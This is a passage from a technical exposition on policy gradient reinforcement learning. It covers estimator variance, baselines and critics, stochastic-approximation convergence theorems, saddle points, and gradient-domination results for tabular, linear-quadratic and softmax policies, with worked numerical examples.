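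The estimate can be much noisier in unstable systems, where small disturbances grow from step to step. Han and Yang (2026) prove in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* that its variance can then grow exponentially with the length of the run.

### Rare rewards and nearly finished policies

Suppose the reward is nonzero only in a rare kind of run, which occurs with probability ε. Without a baseline, only those runs can produce an update. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that, along any direction, the average update is at most √ε times the root-mean-square size of an update. Averaging over N runs improves this ratio by a factor of √N, so REINFORCE needs at least about 1/ε runs before the signal matches the noise. Using the expected reward as a baseline hardly helps, because the expected reward is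 close to zero.

ε shrinks quickly when many steps all have to go right. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, then ε = p^n, and *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) derives a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to p^(n/2). With p = 0.9 and 100 steps, about one run in 38,000 succeeds. The total reward is still between 0 and 1, so the variance itself obeys the mild bound above. The signal is what disappears.

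The relative noise can also rise as the policy improves. When the bandit's action probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the expected reward is 0.99, and the variance with the expected reward as the baseline is only 0.015. But the squared length of the gradient has shrunk even more, so the variance is about 87 times the squared length, compared with 0.7 times at the start. Most samples are now of the best action and leave the policy almost unchanged, while the occasional sample of another action causes a comparatively large update.

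Han and Yang find the same pattern in control problems with a Gaussian policy, which draws its action from a bell curve of width σ. In a one-step linear problem with varied starting states, the noise-to-signal ratio grows as 1/σ² as σ shrinks. The best policy in their linear problems is deterministic, so the Gaussian policy can approach it only if σ shrinks towards zero. In their experiments, gradient ascent with exact gradients moved towards such a policy, but with sampled gradients it often failed to converge.

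### Averaging more runs

Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N and introduces no bias. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many runs, which is slow when each run involves a physical robot or a long computation.

In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019), Papini, Pirotta and Restelli derive the improvement in J that an update guarantees with high probability, then choose the batch size that maximises this improvement per run. This batch size is proportional to one over the squared length of the estimated gradient. If the estimated gradient becomes ten times shorter, the batch has to become a hundred times larger, so updates need the most runs near a stationary point.

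### Giving actions credit only for later rewards

Dropping the rewards that came before each action, as in the derivation above, doesn't bias the estimate. Papini and colleagues compare bounds on the variance of the two versions with discounted rewards. The bound for plain REINFORCE grows in proportion to T, while the bound for the version that counts only later rewards levels off. At γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the second bound is about a tenth of the first. But the change has no effect if the only reward arrives at the end of the run, because that reward comes after every action. Williams found REINFORCE especially slow on such tasks, since it spreads the credit or blame evenly over all the steps.

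Tasks that never end raise a further problem because they have no final return to wait for. Unbiased methods can split the run at each visit to a chosen state, but those visits may be rare, and a system that observes only part of the state may not be able to detect them.

Baxter and Bartlett designed the GPOMDP algorithm for this situation. It keeps a fading sum of scores, z, called an eligibility trace. After each action, the update is

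z ← βz + ∇log π(a_t|s_t)

where β is between 0 and 1. The algorithm multiplies each reward by the current z and averages the products over the run. An action's share in the credit for a reward thus shrinks by a factor of β with every further step between them. The method stores only two numbers per policy parameter. An alternative, which cuts off the trace after n steps, has to remember the last n scores.

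Fading the trace makes the estimate biased, because actions with slow effects get too little credit. Baxter and Bartlett prove that the bias vanishes as β approaches 1, but the variance rises at the same time. They show that the bias is small if 1/(1 − β) is larger than the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops affecting where the system is. If the mixing time is ten steps, β can be not far above 0.9, but if it is a thousand steps, β must be above 0.999.

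### Learning a critic

An actor-critic method trains two things at once: the policy, or actor, and a critic that estimates values. The critic can serve purely as a baseline, in which case its errors cause no bias. It can also replace part of the return, which practitioners call bootstrapping. In the simplest form, the system estimates the advantage of an action from a single step as

r + γ V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

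where V̂ is the critic's estimate and s′ is the next state. This removes the noise from everything that happens after s′, but errors in V̂(s′) now affect the average update.

Bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic can even reverse the direction of the update, as the corridor from earlier shows. At p = 0.5, the true values of its three squares are −12, −10 and −6, and the slope of J is 8. Suppose the critic values the first and third squares correctly but estimates the middle one at −13. Bootstrapping then makes moves into the middle square look worse than they are, and the estimated slope averages −4. The system would lower p when it should raise it, and more samples would not correct the mistake. If the same critic served only as a baseline, the average would still be 8.

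Many algorithms fall between these extremes, using the observed rewards for some number of steps and the critic's estimate after that. A parameter λ sets the balance between the two. At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, and lowering λ usually reduces noise but increases bias.

The compatible critic of Sutton and colleagues avoids the bias because it is linear in the components of the score and is the best least-squares fit to Q. The corridor has only one parameter, so such a critic has one weight and must assign the same preference to all three squares. At p = 0.5, the best fit makes "right" better than "left" by 2/3 everywhere. The true differences are +2, −6 and +10, so the critic is wrong in every square, but its errors cancel because the policy can't treat the squares differently either. The system makes 12 visits on average, which gives a slope of 12 × 2/3 = 8, exactly the right value.

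This guarantee is hard to use in practice. The critic needs as many weights as the policy has parameters, and it has to fit Q again each time the policy changes. Sutton and colleagues also report Tsitsiklis's remark that a linear critic may be the only kind that satisfies the condition.

A perfectly accurate critic does not always give the best gradient estimates. In an example from Greensmith and colleagues, every reward is the same positive constant, so all policies are equally good and the gradient is zero. If the system multiplies each score by the true value of the next state, the updates are noisy because that value is positive. A critic that wrongly estimates every value as zero makes every update zero, which is correct.

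Whether a critic is worth its bias depends on the number of runs per update, since larger batches reduce noise but not bias. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, comparing PPO, which has a critic, with GRPO, which uses group averages instead. On HalfCheetah, every estimator with a critic aligned less well with the true gradient on average than the one without, but the estimators with a critic had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

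They also trained a language model to do command-line tasks. With batches of 128 and 512 runs, the versions with a critic scored up to 5.9 points higher than those without one. With batches of 2,048, all versions were within 0.6 points of each other. A batch of 128 with a critic matched the result of a batch of 512 without one, using about a quarter of the computation. Each setting was trained only once, so the exact margins are uncertain, but a mathematics task in which each setting was trained three times showed the same pattern.

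Much of the benefit may come from the baseline alone. In the control tasks, a critic used only as a baseline scored almost exactly the same as one with light bootstrapping at every batch size.

### Differentiating through the random draw

REINFORCE uses only the value of the reward. If the reward has a known slope with respect to the action, the system can use that too. Williams describes how to do this for a Gaussian policy by writing the action as

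y = μ + σz

where μ is the mean, σ is the width and z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. For a given z, the action is a smooth function of μ and σ, so the chain rule applies. The slope of the reward with respect to μ is r′(y), and with respect to σ it is r′(y) z.

The gain can be enormous. Take the reward r(y) = −y² with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, where the true slope of J with respect to μ is −2. From a single sample, the variances are:

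| Estimator | Variance |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 114 |
| REINFORCE, expected reward as baseline | 8.1 |
| Differentiating through the draw | 0.04 |

REINFORCE has to infer the slope from small differences in reward between nearby actions, while the chain rule supplies it directly.

This method needs a reward with a known and useful slope, which excludes human verdicts and rules with thresholds. It also needs an action that varies smoothly with the parameters. Williams points out that it fails for a unit that outputs either 0 or 1, and the same problem arises with any choice between separate actions, such as moving left or right, or choosing a word.

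In longer tasks, the chain rule must also pass through the environment, so this method needs a differentiable model of how states change. *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models* (2023) gives an example in which the state is multiplied by a constant a at every step. If a is 1.1, a small change at the start is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, and the slopes grow with it. The variance of the gradient estimate then rises exponentially with the length of the run, so unstable systems make this method's estimates noisy too.

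## What do the general convergence theorems guarantee?

A REINFORCE update equals a gradient step plus an error that averages to zero. Statisticians studied such procedures, called stochastic approximation, decades before anyone applied them to policies. Their theory explains when the errors cancel out in the long run. For policies in general, it guarantees only that the gradient tends to zero, not that the policy approaches a local optimum.

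### Two conditions on the step sizes

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the level x at which an experiment gives a chosen average response c. The average response rises with x, but the experimenter doesn't know the curve and sees only noisy readings. Robbins and Monro's rule adjusts the level after each reading y:

x_{k+1} = x_k + α_k (c − y_k)

For example, to find the dose to which half of all subjects respond, the experimenter lowers the dose by α_k/2 after a response and raises it by α_k/2 after no response. Robbins and Monro proved, under mild assumptions about the curve, that the average squared distance from the right dose shrinks to zero if the step sizes satisfy two conditions. In their modern form these are

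Σ α_k = ∞ and Σ α_k² < ∞

Step sizes of 1/k satisfy both conditions. Policy gradient methods use the same rule to look for a point where the gradient of J is zero. Unlike Robbins and Monro's curve, which crosses its target only once, this gradient can be zero at many points.

The first condition ensures that the system can move far enough. Suppose the step size starts at 1 and halves after every update, so that the step sizes add up to 2. In the two-action bandit with J = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the slope never exceeds 1/4, so even with exact gradients x can move by at most 0.5. A system that starts at x = −5 ends below −4.5, where J is only about 0.01.

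The second condition limits the effect of noise. If each error has variance σ² and the errors are uncorrelated, those from step n onward contribute a variance of σ² times the sum of the remaining α_k². When the whole sum is finite, this remainder shrinks to zero as n grows, so late errors can't move the system far. With a constant step size, the effect of the errors never dies out. On the hill J = −x² with σ² = 1, a constant step of 0.1 keeps x at a typical distance of 0.17 from the summit. A step of 0.01 reduces the distance to 0.05, but the climb takes about ten times as many updates.

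Steps of 1/√k just miss the second condition, because their squares are 1/k and the sum of 1/k is infinite. But this condition is not always necessary. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) proves convergence for steps of 1/k^p with 0 < p ≤ 1, provided that the errors are bounded and the objective meets some further assumptions.

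### From noisy updates to a smooth path

The usual proof compares the updates with a differential equation. Dividing the update by its step size gives

(θ_{k+1} − θ_k)/α_k = ∇J(θ_k) + error

If we treat α_k as elapsed time, the left side is the rate at which θ changes. As the steps shrink, the path of θ increasingly resembles a solution of dθ/dt = ∇J(θ), which climbs J smoothly and without noise.

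The noise matters less as the step size shrinks. Over a stretch of time of length 1, a step size of 0.01 gives 100 updates, and their errors add up to a variance of 100 × 0.01² × σ² = 0.01σ². A step size of 0.0001 gives 10,000 updates, but the variance is only 0.0001σ². The gradient's contribution is about the same in both cases.

Along the smooth path, the chain rule gives dJ/dt = |∇J|², so J rises wherever the gradient is not zero. J has an upper limit, so its total rise is finite. The first condition on the step sizes makes the total elapsed time infinite, which gives the gradient time to approach zero.

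This argument can fail if θ is unbounded. Mertikopoulos and colleagues describe a flow in which every path sinks towards height 0, then construct another path that stays at height 1 forever, yet matches the flow more and more closely over any fixed stretch of time. This is possible because the constructed path runs off to infinity, where the flow is almost level. Many proofs avoid this by assuming that θ stays bounded. Mertikopoulos and colleagues instead derive boundedness from assumptions about the objective, including that its gradient is close to zero only within a bounded region. They conclude that, with probability 1, θ approaches a connected set of stationary points that all have the same value.

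### A bound for a finite number of updates

Results about the limit say nothing about how long it takes to get there. A more recent kind of argument does, and it needs only a few lines of algebra. It assumes that J is L-smooth, which means that when θ moves some distance, the gradient changes by at most L times that distance. J can then fall short of a straight-line prediction by at most a quadratic term:

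J(θ′) ≥ J(θ) + ∇J(θ)·(θ′ − θ) − (L/2) |θ′ − θ|²

Now let θ′ be the result of one noisy update with step size α. The error averages to zero and has a variance of at most σ², so the average squared length of the update is at most α²(|∇J|² + σ²). Averaging over the error gives

E[J(θ′)] ≥ J(θ) + α(1 − αL/2) |∇J|² − (α²L/2) σ²

If α is at most 1/L, the factor in brackets is at least 1/2. Each update therefore raises J on average by at least (α/2)|∇J|² − (α²L/2)σ². Over T updates these gains add up to at most J* − J₀, the distance from the starting value to the best possible one. Rearranging gives

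average of E|∇J|² over T updates ≤ 2(J* − J₀)/(αT) + αLσ²

The first term comes from the limit on how much J can improve. A steep slope produces a gain, and J can gain at most J* − J₀ in total, so the slope can't stay steep for long. More updates make this term smaller. The second term comes from the noise, and more updates can't remove it while α is fixed.

Since a larger α shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, the best choice makes them equal:

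α = √(2(J* − J₀)/(Lσ²T))

The bound is then 2σ√(2L(J* − J₀)/T) once T is large enough for α to be below 1/L, and it falls as 1/√T. The bound is on the squared gradient, so halving the gradient's typical length takes 16 times as many updates. With exact gradients and α = 1/L, the bound is 2L(J* − J₀)/T, and halving the length takes only four times as many.

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved a version of this bound that also allows the step size to vary. The bound applies to an average over the whole run and doesn't cover the final θ, so their method returns the θ from a randomly chosen step. When the step size is constant, the expected squared gradient at that θ equals the average. Picking the step with the smallest gradient would be better, but the true gradient is unknown. They also propose doing several runs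 and using extra samples to compare the results.

For example, the three-action bandit from earlier starts at J = 0.52, so J* − J₀ is 0.48. Mei and colleagues' limit on the curvature gives L = 5/2, and with the expected reward as a baseline, the noise variance is below 0.15 for every policy. For 10,000 updates, the best step size is 0.016 and the bound is 0.012. The typical gradient along the run therefore has length at most 0.11, compared with 0.26 at the start.

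L is much larger for longer tasks. For discounted rewards, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for L that grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. If the reward, the length of the score and the score's rate of change are all at most 1, L is about 2,000 at γ = 0.9 and about 2 million at γ = 0.99. The theorem's guarantee then covers only tiny step sizes. For tabular softmax policies on tasks of exactly H steps with rewards between 0 and R, *Beyond Stationarity* (Klein, Weissmann and Döring, 2023) gives L = H²R(2 − 1/n), where n is the number of actions. With 100 steps, two actions and rewards up to 1, L is 15,000. These are worst-case figures, so larger step sizes may work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

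The bound also assumes that errors average to zero. In an endless task, cutting every run off at a fixed length violates this assumption, because the rewards after the cut are missing. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the length at random. Each step of a run continues with probability √γ, and a reward t steps away receives a weight of γ^(t/2). The chance of reaching that reward is also γ^(t/2), so on average it counts with the right weight, γ^t. In their tests on a simulated pendulum, this correction improved on ordinary REINFORCE only slightly.

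### A vanishing gradient is not yet a local optimum

The derivation of the bound uses only the slope at the current point and a limit on how fast the slope can change. J* appears only as a ceiling on the total gain, so a small gradient doesn't imply that J is close to J*. In the three-action bandit, a policy that takes the worst action 91% of the time and the best one 9% of the time has a gradient of length 0.10. That is within the theorem's bound after 10,000 updates, but the policy's expected reward is only 0.18.

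Even a gradient of exactly zero need not mean a local optimum. Suppose a system presses one of two buttons twice and earns 1 if the two presses match. It presses the left button with probability p the first time and q the second time, and q does not depend on what it pressed first. Expected reward is

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

At p = q = 0.5, changing either probability alone leaves J at 0.5, so the gradient is zero. But raising both to 0.6 increases J to 0.52, and raising one to 0.6 while lowering the other to 0.4 reduces J to 0.48. The uniformly random policy is therefore a saddle point. Exact gradient ascent that starts there never moves, and it still satisfies the convergence theorems because the gradient is zero.

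Theorem 3 of Sutton and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the policy gradient theorem, covers a system that fits a compatible critic exactly before each update. It assumes that the rewards and the policy's second derivatives are bounded, and that the step sizes tend to zero but have an infinite sum. The squared step sizes don't need to have a finite sum, because the updates contain no noise. Under these assumptions, the gradient of J tends to zero. The paper's abstract and the text around the theorem describe this result as convergence to a "locally optimal policy", but a zero gradient doesn't establish local optimality.

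Zhang and colleagues criticise this "misuse of the term locally-optimal policy" in the literature. They point out that stochastic approximation theory supports the stronger claim only for runs that start near a local optimum. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, found almost no results on how good the stationary points are, but they identify special problems in which every stationary point is an optimal policy.

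### How noise helps at a saddle

Sampling noise can move a system off a saddle where exact gradients would leave it stuck. In the button task without a baseline, a mismatch gets no reward and causes no update. A match pushes both logits towards the button just pressed. The first match therefore moves the policy off the saddle in a direction that increases J.

General results cover strict saddles, where J curves upward in at least one direction. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that the noisy updates have zero probability of converging to a strict saddle from any starting point. Their proof requires the noise to be bounded and to have a minimum strength in every direction. *Almost Sure Saddle Avoidance of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2023) extends such results to methods with momentum, in which each update includes part of the previous one.

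These theorems don't bound how long the parameters can stay near a saddle point. Zhang and colleagues do bound this time for a policy gradient method that periodically takes an unusually large step. The large steps amplify the noise, including its component in directions that lead away from the saddle. With high probability, the method reaches a point where the gradient's norm is at most ε and J curves upward only slightly, if at all, in any direction. If every saddle is strict, such points approximate local optima.

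The number of updates in this guarantee grows roughly as 1/ε⁹, so halving ε multiplies it by more than 500, compared with 16 for the plain bound on the gradient. The proof also requires all rewards to have the same sign and be bounded away from zero, because a reward of zero produces no update and so no noise. Adding a constant to every reward can meet this requirement, but without a baseline it also adds noise.

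On the pendulum, the method with occasional large steps reached higher returns than REINFORCE when all rewards were negative. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that some were positive, the returns were lower and varied more across the 30 runs. The researchers suggest that different runs may have ended at different saddles or other stationary points, but the reported returns alone can't confirm this.

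A further condition, that the score vary by at least some fixed amount in every direction for every θ, is harder to satisfy. A two-action softmax policy meets it only if the logits stay bounded, because the variance of the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one action. That variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that common policies, including softmax, meet the condition easily. Agarwal and colleagues add that escaping saddles does not by itself lead to the best policy, because the curvature can also be vanishingly small.

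### Actor-critic methods at two speeds

Actor-critic methods pose a further difficulty, because the critic has to learn the values of a policy that keeps changing. The standard solution uses two sequences of step sizes. Both satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, but the actor's steps shrink faster, so the ratio of the actor's step to the critic's tends to zero. For example, if the critic's step at update k is 1/k^0.6 and the actor's is 1/k, the actor's step is a hundredth of the critic's after 100,000 updates.

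The policy then changes slowly enough for the critic to settle on the current policy's values, so the actor updates almost as if the critic had already converged. The proof therefore uses two differential equations, one for the critic under a fixed policy and one for the actor, with the critic replaced by the values it converges to for each policy.

In *Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2007), Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues credit Konda and Tsitsiklis with an earlier convergence proof for a critic that bootstraps, and extend the result to actors whose updates bootstrap too. Their proof covers tasks that never end, with average reward as the objective and a critic that is linear in chosen features of the state. They could not prove that the policy parameters stay bounded, so the proof includes a step that returns the parameters to a fixed region whenever they leave it. In their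 experiments the parameters stayed bounded without this step.

The actor still may not end at a stationary point of J. If the critic's features can't represent the true values, the average update equals the gradient plus an error term, and the actor can stop where the two cancel. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe the end point as a local maximum of average reward plus a measure of the critic's error. Zhang and colleagues' objection to calling the end point a maximum applies even without that error, and they also direct it at studies of actor-critic methods.

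### When the best policy lies at infinity

Softmax policies fit these theorems awkwardly, because no finite θ produces a policy that always takes the same action. The two-action bandit, for example, has no stationary point. Zhang and colleagues state that θ itself converges to a stationary point, which can't be literally true of this bandit, even though it meets their assumptions on the rewards and the score. Here "convergence" can only mean that the gradient tends to zero while the logits keep growing. The bound for T updates still holds because it doesn't require θ to stay bounded.

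The softmax gradient tends to zero as the policy approaches any deterministic policy, including the worst one. The factor π(a|s) makes the slope tiny for rare actions. For an action that the policy almost always takes, the advantage is tiny because the action's value is close to the policy's average. The table shows the three-action bandit when one action has probability 0.998 and the others have 0.001 each.

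| Favoured action | Expected reward | Length of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.999 | 0.0013 |
| Second | 0.899 | 0.0011 |
| Third | 0.102 | 0.0021 |

All three gradients are close to zero, and the smallest belongs to the second-best action. A small gradient may therefore mean that the policy is approaching the best action, or that it nearly always takes a worse one. Mertikopoulos and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming that small gradients occur only in a bounded region. Their theorem on saddles fails to apply for a second reason, since a policy that almost always takes the same action produces almost no noise.

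With exact gradients and under suitable conditions, a tabular softmax policy that almost always chooses suboptimal actions will eventually stop doing so. This result depends on the particular structure of tabular softmax policies and doesn't follow from the general theorems.

### Assumptions that practice breaks

Practical training departs from the theorems in several ways.

With a constant step size, the theorems guarantee convergence only to a neighbourhood of stationary points, whose size depends on the step size and the noise. On the pendulum, Zhang and colleagues found that the squared gradient levelled off with constant steps but kept falling with steps of 1/√k. Stronger results exist for some bandits, even with constant steps.

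Shrinking the steps too early may also slow training or trap it in a poor local optimum. Mertikopoulos and colleagues suggest keeping the step size constant for most of the training and shrinking it at the end. When they trained an image classifier this way, the final phase lowered the training loss no matter when they started it.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradient estimates, so the average update may not point along the gradient. An extreme version would keep only the sign of each estimate. If an estimate is +1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, it averages −1.1, but its sign averages +0.8, so the parameter moves the wrong way on average. Mertikopoulos and colleagues leave adaptive methods to future work.

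When training reuses a batch after an update, it can weight each action by its new probability divided by its old one, which corrects for the change in how often the policy chooses that action. In tasks with several steps, this weighting does not correct for the states in the batch, which still reflect the old policy's behaviour.

**Clipped updates.** PPO limits the effect of these weights. With the common limit of 20%, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it becomes over 20% more probable. This makes the update a biased estimate of ∇J, so the bound above doesn't apply.

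*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu et al., 2026) analyses the main algorithms for training language models and finds that PPO converges to the best policy if its critic is perfect. GRPO has no such guarantee when it treats each token as a separate action. Its group average estimates the value of the prompt, but a later token should be compared with the value of the response so far. In plain REINFORCE without discounting, this difference is harmless because it acts as a baseline. With clipping, it no longer cancels, because it can change the sign of an advantage and therefore which samples clipping removes.

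The problem disappears for tasks with a single response if the whole response counts as one action. Even then, Hu and colleagues find that the guarantee fails under the common practice of dividing by the spread of rewards within the group. Their positive results rely on the Mirror Learning framework, in which each update finds the best policy for a temporary objective. In practice, a few gradient steps on a neural network only move towards that policy, so the guarantees describe an idealised version of the training.

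## When is a stationary point the best policy?

If J were concave in the logits, a zero gradient would guarantee the best policy, but Mei and colleagues show that J is not concave for a three-action bandit. In their example, a policy with equal logits has an expected reward of 0.6667, and a policy with probabilities of 0.18, 0.32 and 0.50 has an expected reward of 0.518. The policy halfway between their logits has probabilities of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42. Concavity would require its expected reward to be at least the average of the other two, 0.5923, but it is 0.5917.

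The shortfall is tiny, but it rules out any proof that relies on concavity. The known global guarantees mostly rely on a weaker property called gradient domination.

### Gradient domination

J satisfies gradient domination if, for some constant C and every θ, the gap between J and its best value J* is at most C times a measure of the gradient's size:

J* − J(θ) ≤ C × (size of the gradient at θ)

At a stationary point the right side is zero, so the policy is the best possible. A small gradient likewise implies a small gap, so a bound on the gradient also limits how far J can be below its maximum.

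The speed of convergence depends on whether the inequality contains the gradient's length or its square. With exact gradients and a step size of 1/L, each update shrinks the gap δ = J* − J by at least |∇J|²/(2L).

- If δ ≤ C|∇J|, each update closes at least δ²/(2LC²) of the gap, and the gap falls as 1/t after t updates.
- If δ ≤ C|∇J|², each update closes at least a fixed fraction 1/(2LC) of the gap, which then falls exponentially.

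If every update closes 1% of the gap, the gap halves every 69 updates. If the gap instead shrinks in proportion to 1/t, halving it takes as many further updates as the system has already made.

### Tabular policies

Agarwal and colleagues prove gradient domination for tabular policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, with the best policy π* in the role of the new policy:

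J* − J = Σ_s d*(s) Σ_a π*(a|s) A(s, a)

Here d*(s) counts the best policy's visits to state s, and A is the current policy's advantage. Let M(s) be the largest advantage of any action in state s. It is never negative, because the advantages average to zero. Replacing the inner sum with M(s) can only raise the right side, so

J* − J ≤ Σ_s d*(s) M(s) ≤ max_s [d*(s)/d(s)] × Σ_s d(s) M(s)

The second step multiplies and divides by d(s), the current policy's visits, and then takes the largest ratio out of the sum.

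The remaining sum, Σ_s d(s) M(s), is the rate at which J initially rises when the policy moves towards always taking the action with the largest advantage in each state. This follows from the policy gradient theorem, which gives the slope of J with respect to π(a|s) as d(s)Q(s, a). At a stationary point, J has no positive slope in any permitted direction, so the sum is zero. The policy is therefore optimal, provided that the largest ratio d*(s)/d(s) is finite.

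That ratio measures whether the current policy visits the states that the best policy visits. Suppose a system starts in a room where it can stop, for a reward of 0.5, or go on to a second room, where one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The current policy always stops, and would take the worthless action if it reached the second room. Going on would therefore earn nothing under this policy, and the choice in the second room doesn't affect J because the system never gets there. No small change in the probabilities improves J, although J is 0.5 and the best value is 1. The ratio is infinite because the best policy visits the second room and the current one doesn't.

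If one training run in ten now starts in the second room, the slope in favour of the good action there is 0.1, so gradient ascent learns it. Going on from the first room is then worth 1, so gradient ascent learns to go on too. In general, d(s) is at least μ(s), the probability that a training run starts in s. The ratio is therefore finite if training can start in every state that the best policy visits. The proof allows training runs to start in different states from the runs on which the policy is judged.

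Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a rate for projected gradient ascent, which moves the probabilities back to valid values after each step. With S states and n actions, some policy along the way is within ε of the best after

64γ S n D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

updates, where D is the largest ratio between the share of time that the best policy spends in a state and μ(s). For ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this exceeds 100 billion updates even if D is 1. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, report that Xiao later improved the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

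### Restricted policies

The tabular proof assumes that the policy can move towards the best action in every state at once, which may be impossible if the policy has shared parameters. Bhandari and Russo found a more general pair of conditions by comparing gradient ascent with policy iteration, a classical algorithm that computes Q for the current policy and then switches to the action with the highest Q in every state.

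Their first condition is that applying this improvement step to any available policy gives another available policy. The second concerns a simpler problem, in which the system chooses a policy for one step and follows the current policy afterwards. This problem must have no suboptimal stationary points. If both conditions hold and the starting states used in training cover the states that matter, every stationary point of J is a best policy.

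The reason is that the policy gradient theorem has no derivative of d(s) or Q(s, a), so J and the one-step objective have the same gradient at the current parameters. If this gradient is zero, the second condition implies that the current policy already solves the one-step problem. By the first condition, no policy at all could do better for one step, so policy iteration could not improve the current policy.

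It isn't enough for the set to contain a best policy. In Bhandari and Russo's counterexample, a system moves between a left and a right state. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right costs nothing, and moving either way costs 2. The policy has one parameter, the probability p of choosing "right" in both states. With γ = 0.9 and equal chances of starting in either state, the expected discounted cost is

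10.5 + 17.5p − 27p²

Always choosing right (p = 1) is best, with a cost of 1. But the cost rises with p until p is about 0.32, so gradient descent from any lower value ends at p = 0, with a cost of 10.5. When p is near zero, policy iteration would choose left in the left state and right in the right state. The policy can't do this because its single parameter sets the same probability of choosing right in both states, so the first condition fails.

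Weaker conditions are enough for tasks with a fixed number of steps and separate parameters for each step. Bhandari and Russo prove that every stationary point is then a best policy if the policy class contains a best policy, the one-step problem with optimal behaviour afterwards has no bad stationary points, and training can start at any stage. The saddle in the task of pressing two matching buttons doesn't contradict this, because the best second press depends on the first, and that policy could not take the first press into account.

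### Linear-quadratic control

Restricted policies satisfy both conditions in a standard control engineering problem. The state is a list of numbers, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the cost of each step is quadratic in both. The best policy is a linear rule, so a natural approach is to run gradient descent on its coefficients.

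In one dimension, suppose that the next state is s + a, each step costs s² + a², and the rule is a = −ks. From s = 1, the total cost is

(1 + k²) / (2k − k²)

for k between 0 and 2. Outside this range the state doesn't shrink and the cost is infinite. The only stationary point is k ≈ 0.62, which is the best rule. In higher dimensions the cost is generally not convex, yet Fazel and colleagues (2018) proved that every stationary point is still optimal.

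Fazel and colleagues worked from explicit formulas for the cost, but Bhandari and Russo's conditions give a shorter explanation. The one-step cost is a convex quadratic in the action, so every stationary point is a minimum. The action that minimises it is a linear function of the state, so improving a linear rule gives another linear rule.

Cen and Chi explain that Fazel and colleagues' inequality bounds the gap between a policy's cost and the optimal cost by a constant times the squared gradient, so exact gradient descent converges exponentially. This requires that the initial policy have finite cost and that the starting states vary in every direction. The second requirement plays the same role as visiting all the important states in a tabular problem.

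### Softmax policies

Agarwal and colleagues' inequality doesn't carry over directly to softmax policies, because the objective's slope with respect to a logit, d(s)π(a|s)A(s, a), is tiny for rare actions. They still prove that exact gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy makes the value of every state converge to its optimum. The theorem requires a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8 and a positive probability of starting in every state, and it gives no rate of convergence.

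In the three-action bandit, the ascent can't settle on the second-best action. With a small enough step size, J never falls and the gradient tends to zero, so the policy must eventually put nearly all its probability on a single action. That action can't be the third, because J starts above 0.1 and rises. If it were the second, J would always stay below 0.9, so the first action would always have to be less than eight times as probable as the third. Otherwise the first action's advantage of 0.1 over the second, weighted by its probability, would at least offset the third's shortfall of 0.8.

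However, the first action's logit always rises and the third's always falls. If the ratio of their probabilities stays below eight, both logits must level off. The three slopes sum to zero, so the sum of the logits is constant and the second logit levels off too. The first action's probability then stays above some positive minimum, and the slope of its logit, π(a)(1 − J), can't tend to zero. This contradicts the assumption, so J must approach 1. Agarwal and colleagues' proof for several states also works by contradiction, but is much harder because the action values change during training.

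The condition on starting states can't simply be dropped. Mei and colleagues describe a problem made of separate bandits, each a state that the system never leaves. If no run ever starts in a particular bandit, the gradient for that bandit's policy is always zero, so the policy never improves.

### How fast softmax ascent converges

Mei and colleagues found an inequality that gives a rate. In a bandit with one best action a*,

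|∇J| ≥ π(a*) (J* − J)

The inequality holds because the right side is the slope for the best action's logit, and a gradient is at least as long as any of its components. This is gradient domination with 1/π(a*) in place of the constant C. With several states, the inequality contains the smallest probability of the best action in any state, and the bound also weakens as the number of states and the mismatch in visits grow.

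The inequality would be useless if π(a*) could shrink towards zero during training. But Agarwal and colleagues' theorem implies that π(a*) tends to 1 in the bandit, and a softmax probability is never zero, so it stays above some positive number c. With a step size of 2/5, each update closes at least c²δ²/5 of the gap, which gives

J* − J ≤ 5/(c²t)

If the policy starts with equal probabilities for K actions, c is at least 1/K. For three actions the bound is then 45/t, which guarantees a gap below 0.01 after 4,500 updates. For other starting policies, c can be much smaller and the guarantee much weaker.

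No better analysis could improve the 1/t rate. Near the optimum, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the gap, so the gain from an update is at most proportional to the gap squared. Mei and colleagues prove that for step sizes up to 1, the gap is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best actions. In the three-action bandit Δ is 0.1, so this lower bound is about 0.0017/t, roughly 27,000 times smaller than the upper bound of 45/t. Both bounds shrink as 1/t, but they leave the size of the gap very uncertain. Mei and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds of order 1/t for problems with several states.

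### Entropy regularisation

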